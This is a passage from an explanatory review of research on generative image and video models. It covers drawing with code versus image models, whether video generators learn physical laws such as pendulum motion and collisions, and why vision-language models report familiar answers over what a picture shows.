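Pictures made with code look somewhat worse than those from image models. GPT-4.1 rated visual quality from 0 to 10 and gave GPT-Image-2.5 an average of 5.51, Nano Banana Pro 5.08 and each of the coding models 4.61. The image model Seedream 5.0 Pro got 4.62, so the gap seems modest by this measure. GenOlympiad includes circuits, sheet music and molecular diagrams, which consist of lines and symbols that a program can draw well. The gap is probably larger for photorealistic images, because skin, fur and soft daylight are much harder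 to build out of shapes and gradients.

### Working out the answer first

A language model can also help an image model by rewriting its prompts. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite each prompt for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. The table compares this result with GPT-5.6 Sol's own drawings in code.

| Ability (strict score) | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol writing code |
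|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden calculation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Readable text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Requests against common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Consistency across the picture | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Symbols and notation | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
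| Overall | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The last two columns used the same language model to work out what to draw, so the difference between them comes mainly from how the picture was made. Rewriting the prompts gained 18.1 points, and replacing the image model with code gained only 4.5 more. Most of the advantage of code on this test therefore seems to come from working out what to draw. GPT-Image-2.5 could already produce many of the correct pictures, but not from the original prompts, so much of its failure was what Vafa and colleagues call a steerability gap.

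One prompt shows why results on hidden calculations improved so much. It describes a board with two football results, in which the Swifts and Otters drew 1–1 and the Otters beat the Badgers 2–0. The captain of the bottom team must be celebrating, and three substitutes from the top team must sit with their heads in their hands. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none. The Badgers wear purple and the Otters green, so a rewritten prompt can ask for a cheering captain in purple and three miserable players in green, which is an ordinary scene for an image model.

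Hu and colleagues had tried to avoid tasks that a language model could simplify by calculating the answer and describing the final picture. Judging by the size of the gain, many such tasks remained.

Rewriting the prompt helps less with counting. If the rewritten prompt specifies sixteen sixes and seven fives, the image model no longer has to work out the sum, but it still has to draw exactly that many of each.

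Rewriting did not help with spatial reasoning. Solving a perspective problem requires the position and angle of every edge, which are hard to convey in a prompt. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they described edge maps to an image editor in words. A program can use the numbers directly, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well on these tasks when it wrote code.

With rewriting, the strict spatial score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, but this could be partly chance. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time on the original prompts, its spatial score was 16.5, and its score on symbols changed by 7 points. The relaxed spatial score also barely changed with rewriting, from 34.6 to 34.3. But a different rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, lowered the strict spatial score further, to 8.9. Perhaps the added text makes the image model follow the layout less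 closely.

### ChatGPT's thinking mode

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a similar step in the product, a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. Before drawing, the system can search the web and plan the picture, including how its elements are arranged. It can also check its output and produce up to eight matching pictures from one prompt. Free users get only the instant mode, which lacks these steps.

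The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not disclose the architecture. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the generator receives the reasoning as a longer prompt, as in the rewriting experiment, or in some other form. GenOlympiad has no separate score for thinking mode, so the mode's effect on these tasks is unknown.

Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it draws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. This may explain why it scored 38.1 on hidden calculations, compared with 6.5 for GPT-Image-2.5. After GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 overtook Nano Banana Pro on all nine abilities. Nano Banana Pro's lead may therefore come more from its reasoning than from its drawing.

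Reasoning has not removed the spatial problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that OpenAI acknowledges Images 2.0 can still have trouble with origami instructions and Rubik's Cubes.

### General training or dedicated control?

Supporters of general training can cite these results as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are general models that people use for writing, research and software, and it is very unlikely that anyone trained them to arrange dice. They make pictures with the same reasoning and programming abilities they use for other tasks. Sutton argued for methods that make use of more computation, and a model uses more computation when it reasons before drawing.

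The two rewriting models offer some direct evidence for this view. PromptEnhancer-32B, which was built to rewrite prompts for image generators, left GPT-Image-2.5's strict score almost unchanged at 15.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, more than doubled the score. But the two models surely differ in much more than their purpose, and a specialised rewriter as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol might do even better.

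Supporters of dedicated control can reply that somebody had to add the language model. In the rewriting experiment, it is a separate system used only to make the picture match the request. In the coding experiment, the researchers also wrote instructions about calculating quantities, and a browser ran the program exactly. The resulting loop over a list of dice is the same kind of mechanism as the program that draws seven cups.

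But people no longer have to write a new program for each request, because GPT-6 Astra can write it. General training can therefore supply dedicated control when a user needs it. The ability to reason and program seems best counted as general training, and the rewriting step and drawing instructions as a small amount of dedicated control.

Neither view gives the strict claim much support, because the improvement from 14.9 to 33.0 came without any change to the size of the image model. An advocate of scale could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons well partly because of its size. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the rewriting experiment with language models that differ only in size.

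## Whether video models learn physical laws: two experiments

Even GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures in code, failed most of GenOlympiad's tasks on physical consistency. Such requirements are harder to avoid in video. A user who asks for a clip of a lamp swinging from a ceiling won't specify how long each swing should take, but the clip is wrong if the lamp hangs still at an angle or speeds up for no reason. A generator that had learned the laws of motion would get this right even in scenes nobody has filmed, while one that had only learned what filmed scenes usually look like would go wrong in unusual ones.

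Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025) makes the case for scale. Language models went from one system per task to a single general system after developers trained large models on text from across the web, and the researchers argue that video models are on the same path. They prompted Google's Veo 3 and examined the eight-second videos it produced. They report that Veo 3 could outline objects, edit pictures, simulate tool use and understand some physical properties without having been explicitly trained to. To show how fast performance was improving, they also compared it with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

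This supports only the loose claim, because the comparison does not isolate size. The source of the abilities is also unclear. A language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the video generator, and the researchers acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably comes from the language model. Outsiders also don't know what was in Veo's training videos, so a correct prediction may come from a learned law or from a very similar clip in the training data.

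### Balls in a simulator

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues removed the uncertainty about training data by training models from scratch on simulated videos. The videos show coloured balls in a two-dimensional world of 10 by 10 units. In each video, a ball moves sideways at constant speed, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. All balls have the same density, so their mass follows from their size. The model receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the balls' velocities, and generates the rest.

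The researchers trained diffusion models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. To score a generated video, software finds the centre of each ball in every frame, calculates its velocity v, and compares this with the correct velocity v̂ from the simulator:

e = average of |v − v̂| over all balls and frames

Even the simulator's own videos have an error of about 0.010 for a ball moving at constant speed, because measuring positions from pixels is slightly inaccurate.

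The balls in the training videos had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. On new videos within these ranges, the smallest model trained on the fewest videos had an error of 0.022 for balls moving at constant speed. The 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, almost as low as possible.

The out-of-distribution test used radii from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 1.5 to 2.0, and speeds from 0 to 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6. On this test, the same 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427. The 89.5-million-parameter model's error showed no clear trend as the training set grew, going from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Collisions and falling balls followed the same pattern. Errors were a few hundredths at most on familiar motion, but on unfamiliar motion they were roughly 0.15 to 0.3 for collisions and 0.3 to 0.4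 for falls.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with more crowded scenes, where balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations out of training and asked ten people whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

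| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

With the same 60 combinations, the larger model made fewer than half as many implausible videos, which is direct evidence that size helps. Kang and colleagues conclude that a wider variety of combinations matters more than a larger number of videos. The table does not fully separate these two effects, because each added combination came with another 100,000 videos. But the model trained on six combinations handled new videos of those six well, so a shortage of videos probably wasn't its main problem.

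### Copying similar examples

To find out why the models failed on unfamiliar speeds, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on videos of balls moving left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4. When they showed it slower balls, it tended to speed them up towards the trained range. They then added mirror images of the training videos, in which the balls moved right to left. With these added, the model sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn round after the opening frames.

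They call this *case-based* generalisation. The model handles a new case by imitating a similar training example instead of applying a rule such as "a ball keeps its velocity". But what counts as similar is not obvious. A ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to a ball moving right at 2.5 than to any ball moving left, yet some balls reversed direction.

To test which features most influence a model's predictions, the researchers made pairs of features conflict. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square immediately after the opening frames, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so the model matched examples by colour rather than shape. Comparing the other pairs ranked the features from most to least influential as colour, size, velocity and shape. When every ball was red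 and the features did not conflict, the predictions stayed accurate.

The order may come from how many pixels each feature affects. Changing an object's colour alters almost every pixel in it, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this idea with a red ring and a blue ball, since turning a ring into a ball means filling in the hole, which changes more pixels. The models no longer always preserved colour. They sometimes turned the ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. This supports the explanation and suggests that the models were tracking the scene's appearance more than its objects.

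But the models did more than look up single examples. When training left out a small range of speeds, they handled the missing speeds correctly, but they failed when the gap was large, for instance when training covered only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. In collisions, they did well on missing speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on speeds outside the trained region.

### Is scaling alone insufficient?

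Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover physical laws. Their experiment tests the strict claim unusually well because it varied only scale, making the models about fourteen times larger and the training sets a hundred times larger. This did not consistently improve results on unfamiliar object speeds and sizes.

Model size may not have been the obstacle, even though the largest model tested, with 456 million parameters, is about a thirtieth of the size of a 14-billion-parameter generator such as Wan2.2. Every training video fits both the rule that balls keep their speed and the rule that balls move at speeds between 1 and 4. Training does not penalise a model for learning the second rule, and the best model already predicted familiar motion almost perfectly. More videos of the same kind could hardly teach it which rule was right, just as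 more captions with the same errors would not fix the seven cups.

A better objection is that the test may be too far from ordinary use. Web videos show objects at a huge range of speeds and sizes, so most requests would require a model to recombine things it has seen, and scale helped a great deal with recombination. Kang and colleagues reply that real video varies continuously in so many ways, such as speed, camera position and background, that training data will never cover it as well as text covers language.

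The researchers' results also count against the idea that more explicit information would be enough where scale failed. For collisions, they gave a model the starting conditions as numbers or as a written description, in addition to the frames. The numbers made the error on unfamiliar motion slightly larger and the description made it much larger, perhaps because the model overfitted to the added input.

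### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026). They adapted six existing image-to-video models, including Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling while an earthquake shakes the building. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

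The lamp and its rod form a rigid pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical and u is the sideways position of the ceiling, the motion follows

θ″ + 2ζω·θ′ + ω²·sin θ = −(u″/L)·cos θ, with ω² = g/L

One prime marks a rate of change over time, and two primes mark an acceleration. L is the length of an ideal pendulum with the same period, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ζ is a damping constant of 0.005. The term with ζ makes the swing die away slowly, and the term with sin θ pulls the lamp back towards the vertical. The right-hand side is the push from the moving ceiling.

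The training set had 5,206 videos of this motion, based on 91 earthquake records and 15 buildings, with eight lamp shapes and five lengths. Li and colleagues froze each model's original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. Each model received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, measurements of the ceiling's position taken 120 times a second, and two numbers for the lamp's length. The loss was the usual squared error, with no term for physics. Each model then generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, starting each new piece from the one it had just generated.

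After training, the lamp in Wan's videos was on average 18.7 millimetres from its correct horizontal position, less than one pixel. But a model could make errors this small without having learned the law, because most swings in an earthquake are small and a crude approximation describes small swings well. Li and colleagues therefore tested three effects, from easiest to hardest. The table gives each effect's size as a share of the swing's squared displacement in two-second training clips.

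| Tier | Effect | Size in training | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency | the swing itself | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | The rigid rod keeps the lamp on an arc, so it rises at both ends of the swing | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6 after a two-second history, 1 of 6 from a single frame |

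The third effect arises because sin θ grows more slowly than θ, so the pull back towards the vertical is weaker at wide angles than a simple proportional rule would predict. The period is

T(θ₀) = T₀·(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where θ₀ is the widest angle in radians and T₀ is the period of very small swings. The full formula gives a period 0.2% above T₀ at 10 degrees and 7.3% above it at 60 degrees, so the period lengthens by 7.1% between the two. For a lamp with L = 1.13 metres, this means about 2.14 seconds at 10 degrees and 2.29 seconds at 60.

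A model could have left out this effect with almost no increase in its training loss. The effect amounted to only 0.74% of the squared displacement, and most of that came from the 1% of clips in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees.

To test for it, Li and colleagues stopped the shaking and released the lamp at angles up to 60 degrees. Each model first received a two-second video of a correct swing that ended in the release position. A model passed if its period was closer to the correct one than to that of a pendulum whose period never changes. All the models except SANA-Video 2.0 lengthened the period for wide swings. The five models' median lengthening ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct amount, so they had learned the direction and rough size of the effect but not its exact value.

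Copying the period from the history explains little of the lengthening in the models' output. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the history with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but had a period independent of its width. The lengthening fell by only 2 to 20 percentage points.

The results were much worse when the models were given a single frame instead of two seconds of video. Only Wan still lengthened the period, and only in three of four sets of runs. HunyuanVideo and Helios left the lamp motionless in every release from 60 degrees. To predict a pendulum's motion, a model needs both its position and its velocity. Two seconds of video show both, but a single frame shows only the position. In every training video the lamp had started from rest, so a lamp at rest far from the vertical was a new starting point. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can produce a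 wrong video even if it has learned the law, because it may have started from the wrong state.

Brief events were hard to reproduce even with a good history. In a further experiment, Wan learned to show a block rocking and hitting the floor during an earthquake. A real block loses some speed at each impact, but in Wan's videos the loss was at most 31% of the correct amount.

### Why the two results differ

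Both teams ran checks that show pretraining is only part of the explanation. Kang and colleagues trained their main models from scratch, while Li and colleagues started with models already trained on large collections of video.

Li and colleagues also trained two small models without a pretrained generator. Both had roughly half Wan's error on lamps like those in training, and when given a two-second history, both lengthened the period for wide swings. So the ordinary loss can teach this effect without pretraining. But the small models failed on new scenes. Given a picture of three lamps, they merged the lamps into one object in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate, and Wan made each swing at its own period. Wan could also swing the lamp in a real photograph with the right timing, although it had trained only on computer-generated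 lamps.

By contrast, when Kang and colleagues trained Stable Video Diffusion, an older pretrained model, on their ball videos, its error on unfamiliar motion was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. They attribute the higher error to the large difference between web videos and videos of plain coloured balls. Li and colleagues kept the original weights frozen, which may have preserved more of what their models learned in pretraining.

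The training data also differed in how much they overlapped with the test. The lamp videos included rare wide swings, whereas the ball videos included no speeds above 4. Learning from a few weak examples is impressive, but easier than predicting what happens without any.

Li and colleagues tested some lamp lengths outside the training range, and the models extrapolated to them rather than copying the nearest training lamp. The training lamps were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long, and the test included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. The length implied by Wan's motion had a median error of 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. The models did not have to extrapolate far, though, because a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length. These lamps had periods only 7% or 8% outside the trained range, whereas the fastest balls moved 50% faster than any in training.

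The lamp models' extra inputs probably mattered less than their longer history. Kang's models had access to only three frames, while the lamp models had access to 48. The lamp models did need the ceiling's motion, since the swing can't be predicted without it, but they made little use of the numbers for the lamp's length and inferred it from the picture instead. In one test, the researchers changed these numbers enough that the period should have changed by 17%, but the period of Wan's lamp changed by about 0.3%. Adding numbers to the frames did not help with the colliding balls either.

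The two studies are therefore compatible. Video models can learn a law well enough to apply it near their training examples, even if the law hardly affects the loss. Neither study provides evidence that they can apply it far from them. Removing all wide swings from the lamp videos would be a useful next test.

Li and colleagues did not isolate the effect of model size, because their six models also differ in design and training data. The models also became usable only after a special training stage with added inputs. This stage counts as dedicated control over how the lamp responds to the ceiling, even though its loss contained no physics. The study gives stronger support to the view that general methods can learn physical laws than to the strict claim about scale.

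### Reading physics from a model's internal states

A model might also hold information about physics that doesn't show in its videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Wan, CogVideoX and LTX, three video generators with 1.3 to 2 billion parameters. They used two collections of short videos, IntPhys and InfLevel, which show possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through another object.

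A diffusion model has no internal states for a video that somebody else made. Esmati and colleagues obtained them by running the generator backwards, from video to noise. Starting from the compressed video z₁, the software takes 100 small steps against the direction v that the generator predicts at each moment t:

z(t − Δt) = z(t) − Δt·v(z(t), t)

At each step, the researchers record the activity in every layer of the network. They average this activity over the whole video, which gives one list of numbers per layer. They then train a probe to decide from these numbers whether the event was possible. The probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They train it on 60% of the videos and test it on the other 40%.

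Averaged over all layers, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for Wan and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2, a video model trained to predict missing content in its own internal representation. Guessing would give 50%. Wan's higher score is surprising because it was designed to produce videos, whereas V-JEPA 2 was designed to learn useful representations. Probes on the compressed videos did no better than chance, so Wan's network had made the information readable.

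The internal states also encoded position and speed. For videos of falling balls made with Kang's simulator, linear formulas applied to these states recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly in all three generators. They recovered its starting speed almost perfectly in CogVideoX and LTX, and explained 88% of the variation in speed in Wan. This makes it less likely that models get motion wrong because they can't detect how fast things move.

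The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Grounded understanding, as defined earlier, requires both. Esmati and colleagues looked for evidence that the model uses the information by adding noise to one layer at a time during generation. In Wan, noise reduced physical plausibility most when added to the early layers, but the probes worked best around layer 22 of 30. The layers where physics is easiest to read are therefore not the ones that most affect the video. The researchers measured the loss of plausibility with the same probes, not human ratings, so a flaw in the probes would affect both results.

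Esmati and colleagues describe the signal as present even when generated videos break the same laws. The evidence for the broken laws comes from other work, including that of Kang and colleagues. Esmati and colleagues did not have the three generators continue the test scenes and compare the results with the probes, so they did not measure the gap between the signal and the generated videos. Vision-language models show a similar gap when they answer questions about pictures.

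The signal is also weaker in more realistic scenes. On IntPhys 2, which has moving cameras and more complicated hiding places, the probes were right only about 55% to 68% of the time. Using 20 backward steps instead of 100 also lowered the probes' accuracy for Wan from 82% to 57%, even though the software could still reconstruct the video with only mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues take this to mean that the physics lies in the exact path from noise to video. But Li and colleagues generated their lamps in only two steps per piece, so a generator evidently doesn't need a long path to produce correct motion, at least after special training.

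Wan was the smallest of the three generators and had the best probe accuracy, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that larger models learn physics better. Esmati and colleagues suggest that a narrower network has less room for fine texture, so physics makes up more of what it stores. With only three models, all of different designs, the study can't establish whether size explains the result.

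If the model already contains this information, developers could try to use it in generation. Esmati and colleagues propose using such signals to guide generation towards plausible motion, which would be dedicated control built on something the model learned by itself.

### Tests of finished models

Most users will never adapt a model or inspect its internals, so they care about how well finished generators perform. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test based on real recordings. They filmed 66 scenes twice from three angles, for 396 videos in total. In one scene, a row of dominoes falls until a rubber duck standing in the middle interrupts it. The generator receives the beginning of a video and produces the next five seconds. Software then compares the result with the real recording, measuring differences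 in where, when and how much things move, and in the pixels. A score of 100% means that the generated video matches the recording as closely as the second take does.

The best model scored 29.5%, and models that made more realistic videos did not do better on physics. The models tested, such as the first Sora, date from early 2025 or before, so the score is now mainly a historical baseline. A weakness of the method is that a video can lose points for showing a different but equally possible outcome.

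Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by putting two objects in the same scene and checking only the relation between them. For example, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps. Friction and gravity may take any value, but the blocks should arrive together. If a and b are the two quantities that should be equal, the score is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

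Arrival times of 1.0 and 1.5 seconds give a score of 0.8. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 scored highest of six generators, but it averaged only 0.419 across eight kinds of motion. Veo 3.1, a successor to the model in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, averaged 0.379. All six had scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues' results are some evidence that larger models of the same family follow physical laws better, although they write in their introduction that larger networks are not more physically consistent. The average rose from 0.205 to 0.419 between the 5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan2.2, and from 0.148 to 0.199 between the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos-2.5. The gains were uneven, and the larger Cosmos did worse on bouncing balls. The versions may also differ in more than size.

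Some individual scores are hard to interpret. One test measures only whether the correct one of two blocks slides further after a collision, so guessing should succeed about half the time. But all six models scored between 0 and 0.074. Most of their videos probably contained no usable collision. If so, the scores reflect a failure to produce the event more than errors about momentum.

*Apple-π* (2026) examines where the failures begin. It uses 400 mechanics scenes, with quantities such as mass and speed written into the first frame. The model must first reproduce these labels and pick out the objects, then choose the right formula and predict a later state, and finally generate the whole motion. Seedance 2.0, the best of five video models, averaged 0.473 overall but only 0.315 on motion. The image generators GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 averaged about 0.70 overall, largely because they were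 far better at reading labels and choosing formulas. They scored only about 0.41 on motion, for which they drew a few separate frames instead of generating a video.

The test also included a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on video reasoning tasks. It averaged 0.373, compared with 0.267 for the original Wan2.2 and 0.313 for Veo 3.1. But much of the gain over the original came from reproducing the labels, where the score rose from 0.645 to 0.923. The motion score rose only from 0.149 to 0.201. *Apple-π* concludes that large-scale video training and reasoning training both help, but that neither is enough.

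Real accidents are a natural test of case-based generalisation because they begin like ordinary scenes. For *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of falls, spills and similar mishaps, and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. They then had four video models continue a selection of the clips. The models usually returned to routine motion, and human reviewers found the real event in only 6.8% to 14.0% of the continuations.

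The researchers then gave a multimodal language model the opening of each clip and had it add a short warning to the prompt about what was about to go wrong. This raised the rate for Wan-2.7 from 14.0% to 62.2%. Wan-2.7 could show many of the accidents but did not predict them from the pictures alone, a steerability gap like the one in GPT-Image-2.5. The other three models reached only 9.3% to 19.4% with the warning, so the prompt was not their main obstacle. The failure would matter most for a robot that uses a video model to plan its actions, because the model would predict a normal outcome just before an accident.

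## When a model sees one thing and reports another

A user shows a vision-language model a picture of a horse with the wrong number of legs, tells it to consider only the image, and asks how many legs a horse has. The model answers "4". The opposite failure occurs when the user shows it a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, tells it to ignore the image, and asks for the main colour of a watermelon's outer shell. The model answers "red".

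*Seeing or Knowing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and considers two explanations. In failed perception, the model loses the unusual detail before it answers, so it falls back on what is usually true. In failed use, the detail is available inside the model, but the answer does not reliably depend on it. The watermelon example shows that failed perception can't explain everything, since a model that had lost the colour could not have named it.

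A better vision encoder could fix failed perception, but it would do little for a model that already has the visual evidence and answers from memory. Grounded understanding requires a model to both perceive the evidence and use it. Probes found physical information in video generators but didn't show that the generators used it. Questions about pictures can test more directly whether a model uses what it perceives.

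### Redrawing pictures from a model's last layer

Li and colleagues tested for failed perception by trying to redraw pictures from the numbers inside a model. They froze the model, showed it a picture, and took the 256 image tokens after the last layer. A six-layer network converted these into input for a small version of the image generator Sana, which drew a new picture using only that input.

They trained the connecting network and the generator only on ordinary photographs. Training on five-legged animals might have taught the generator to add legs by itself. With only normal animals in its training data, it will, if anything, tend to draw the normal number of legs, so an extra leg in the new picture must come from the model's internal states.

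The test pictures, taken from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), showed animals with an extra leg. Three models scored close to zero at counting the legs. Yet two people who examined the redrawn pictures found the extra leg in 93.4% of those from Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8% of those from each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. The redrawn pictures had lost most of the fine texture. In similar tests with unusual colours, sizes and weights, the unusual feature survived in 92% to 98% of pictures.

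So the models had kept the information about the legs, but this does not show that they had counted them. They may have preserved the animal's shape, as a photograph does, without ever computing the number of legs.

An experiment by Vo and colleagues makes this less likely, at least for one small model. They trained a probe to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal states of LLaVA-OneVision, in a version with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The probe was right 95.3% of the time with the output of the vision encoder and 89.1% with the last layer of the language model. Because the probe is a simple linear classifier, the number of legs must have been easy to read from those states. Yet the full model was right only 49.7% of the time, about as good as guessing, and answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

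Vo and colleagues made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of normal ones, so the probe may have picked up traces of the editing rather than the extra leg. They also tried plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which the probe was right 100% of the time at the last layer and the full model 65.5%. Drawings have no usual number of rectangles, so a model can fail to report what its states contain even when there is no familiar answer to give instead.

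Models may still misperceive harder scenes. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a test in which the best model counted three-dimensional blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while people scored 100%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Can a model follow the picture on request?

For the second explanation, Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples in which a picture contradicts what is usually true. In one example, the Eiffel Tower stands in a desert, and the question is what surrounds it. The correct answer is "desert" if the prompt says to consider only the image, and "cityscape" if it says to ignore the image. Other examples concern colour, the number of parts, and relative size and weight.

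The main measure is *paired accuracy*, the share of examples on which a model gets both versions right. If a is the answer in the picture and b the usual answer, an example counts as correct when

P(a | consider the image) > P(b | consider the image) and P(b | ignore the image) > P(a | ignore the image)

P is the probability the model assigns to each answer. A model that ranks the same answer highest regardless of the instruction scores zero, and one that ranks the answers at random scores 25% on average.

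Li and colleagues tested six models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their average paired accuracy, the share of examples they got right under both instructions, was 14.7%, worse than random choice. They preferred the picture's answer 45.7% of the time when told to use the picture, and the usual answer 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. They were therefore right under exactly one instruction in about 85% of examples (45.7 + 68.9 − 2 × 14.7). In those examples they preferred the same answer both times, so the instruction made no difference to the preferred answer.

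Fine-tuning raised the average to 52.7%. The training set had only 1,136 examples, all about surroundings and similar facts, but the models also improved on colour, approaching 80%. They had evidently learned something more general than the training questions. Gains were smallest for counting and weight, where the models had started at 2.8% and 0.5%. These questions require a further step, such as adding up legs or judging from a tilted balance which object is heavier. A stricter score, which requires the exact wording of both answers, rose from 8.2% to 35.9%.

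### Steering along a single direction

Li and colleagues also looked for where in each model the instruction takes effect. They ran each fine-tuned model twice on the same picture and question, once with each instruction, and copied the output of some attention layers from one run into the other. In all six models, copying the output of a fairly narrow band of layers was enough to switch the answer. They used the fine-tuned models because the original ones followed both instructions too rarely to study.

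At the last layer of this band, they trained a single direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1. To steer a model, software changes its internal state h at the last token of the prompt:

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)·h + c·u

The term uuᵀ·h is the part of h that lies along u. The formula replaces that part with a fixed amount c along u and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and c is −2, the new state is (−2, 4). Depending on its value, c pushes the model towards what the picture shows or what is usually true.

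Li and colleagues then applied the direction to the original models, without the fine-tuned weights or any instruction in the prompt. Paired accuracy averaged 37.7%, 23 points higher than the same models reached with written instructions. Every model improved, by 14.4 to 34.8 points. Random directions at the same layers gave 5.9%, so the gain depends on the specific direction.

This is a very compact form of dedicated control, and it suggests that the original models already had the capacity for much of the control they lacked. But someone still has to choose c for each question, so the instruction is now given as a number instead of in the prompt. The controller in *AROMA* had a similar limit, since it worked well only when it received the correct target.

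### Text, pictures and model size

Each picture in WhatIfVis comes with a sentence that states the same unusual fact, so Li and colleagues could repeat the tests with text in place of the picture. Average paired accuracy was 43.4% with sentences and 14.7% with pictures. In all three model families, the difference was larger in the larger model.

| Family | Smaller model | Text score minus image score | Larger model | Text score minus image score |
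|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 9.1 points | 7 billion | 20.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 18.0 points | 9 billion | 55.8 points |
| Gemma-4 | 2 billion | 26.8 points | 4 billion | 41.5 points |

Users can control how the larger Qwen3.5 model treats a sentence far more reliably than how it treats a picture with the same content. This is a problem for the view that scale will bring every kind of control. If larger models just became better at doing what users ask, the two scores should move closer together or at least rise by similar amounts.

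The gap can widen even when both scores rise, if the text score rises faster, so a wider gap does not by itself mean that control over pictures gets worse with size. Each family also has only two sizes, and the largest model has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The sentences also make some questions easier, because they state details such as the number of legs, which the model would have to count in a picture. On counting questions, the models averaged 60.4% with sentences and 2.8% with pictures. Colour questions require no counting, and there the scores were much closer, at 49.1% and 32.8%. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text score as an upper bound.

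The models were about equally good at ignoring a picture and ignoring a sentence (68.9% and 69.5%), but they followed a sentence 73.9% of the time and a picture only 45.7%. Fine-tuning did not close this gap because it also raised the text score, to 86.3%. Steering narrowed the gap to 15.6 points.

### Why tests of size disagree

Vo and colleagues made small changes to pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo or an extra row to a Sudoku grid. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but averaged 17.05% on counting questions about the altered ones. On animals with an extra leg, the models scored 2.12%, while people who saw the pictures for two seconds scored 93.75%. About three quarters of the models' answers about the altered pictures were the familiar but wrong ones.

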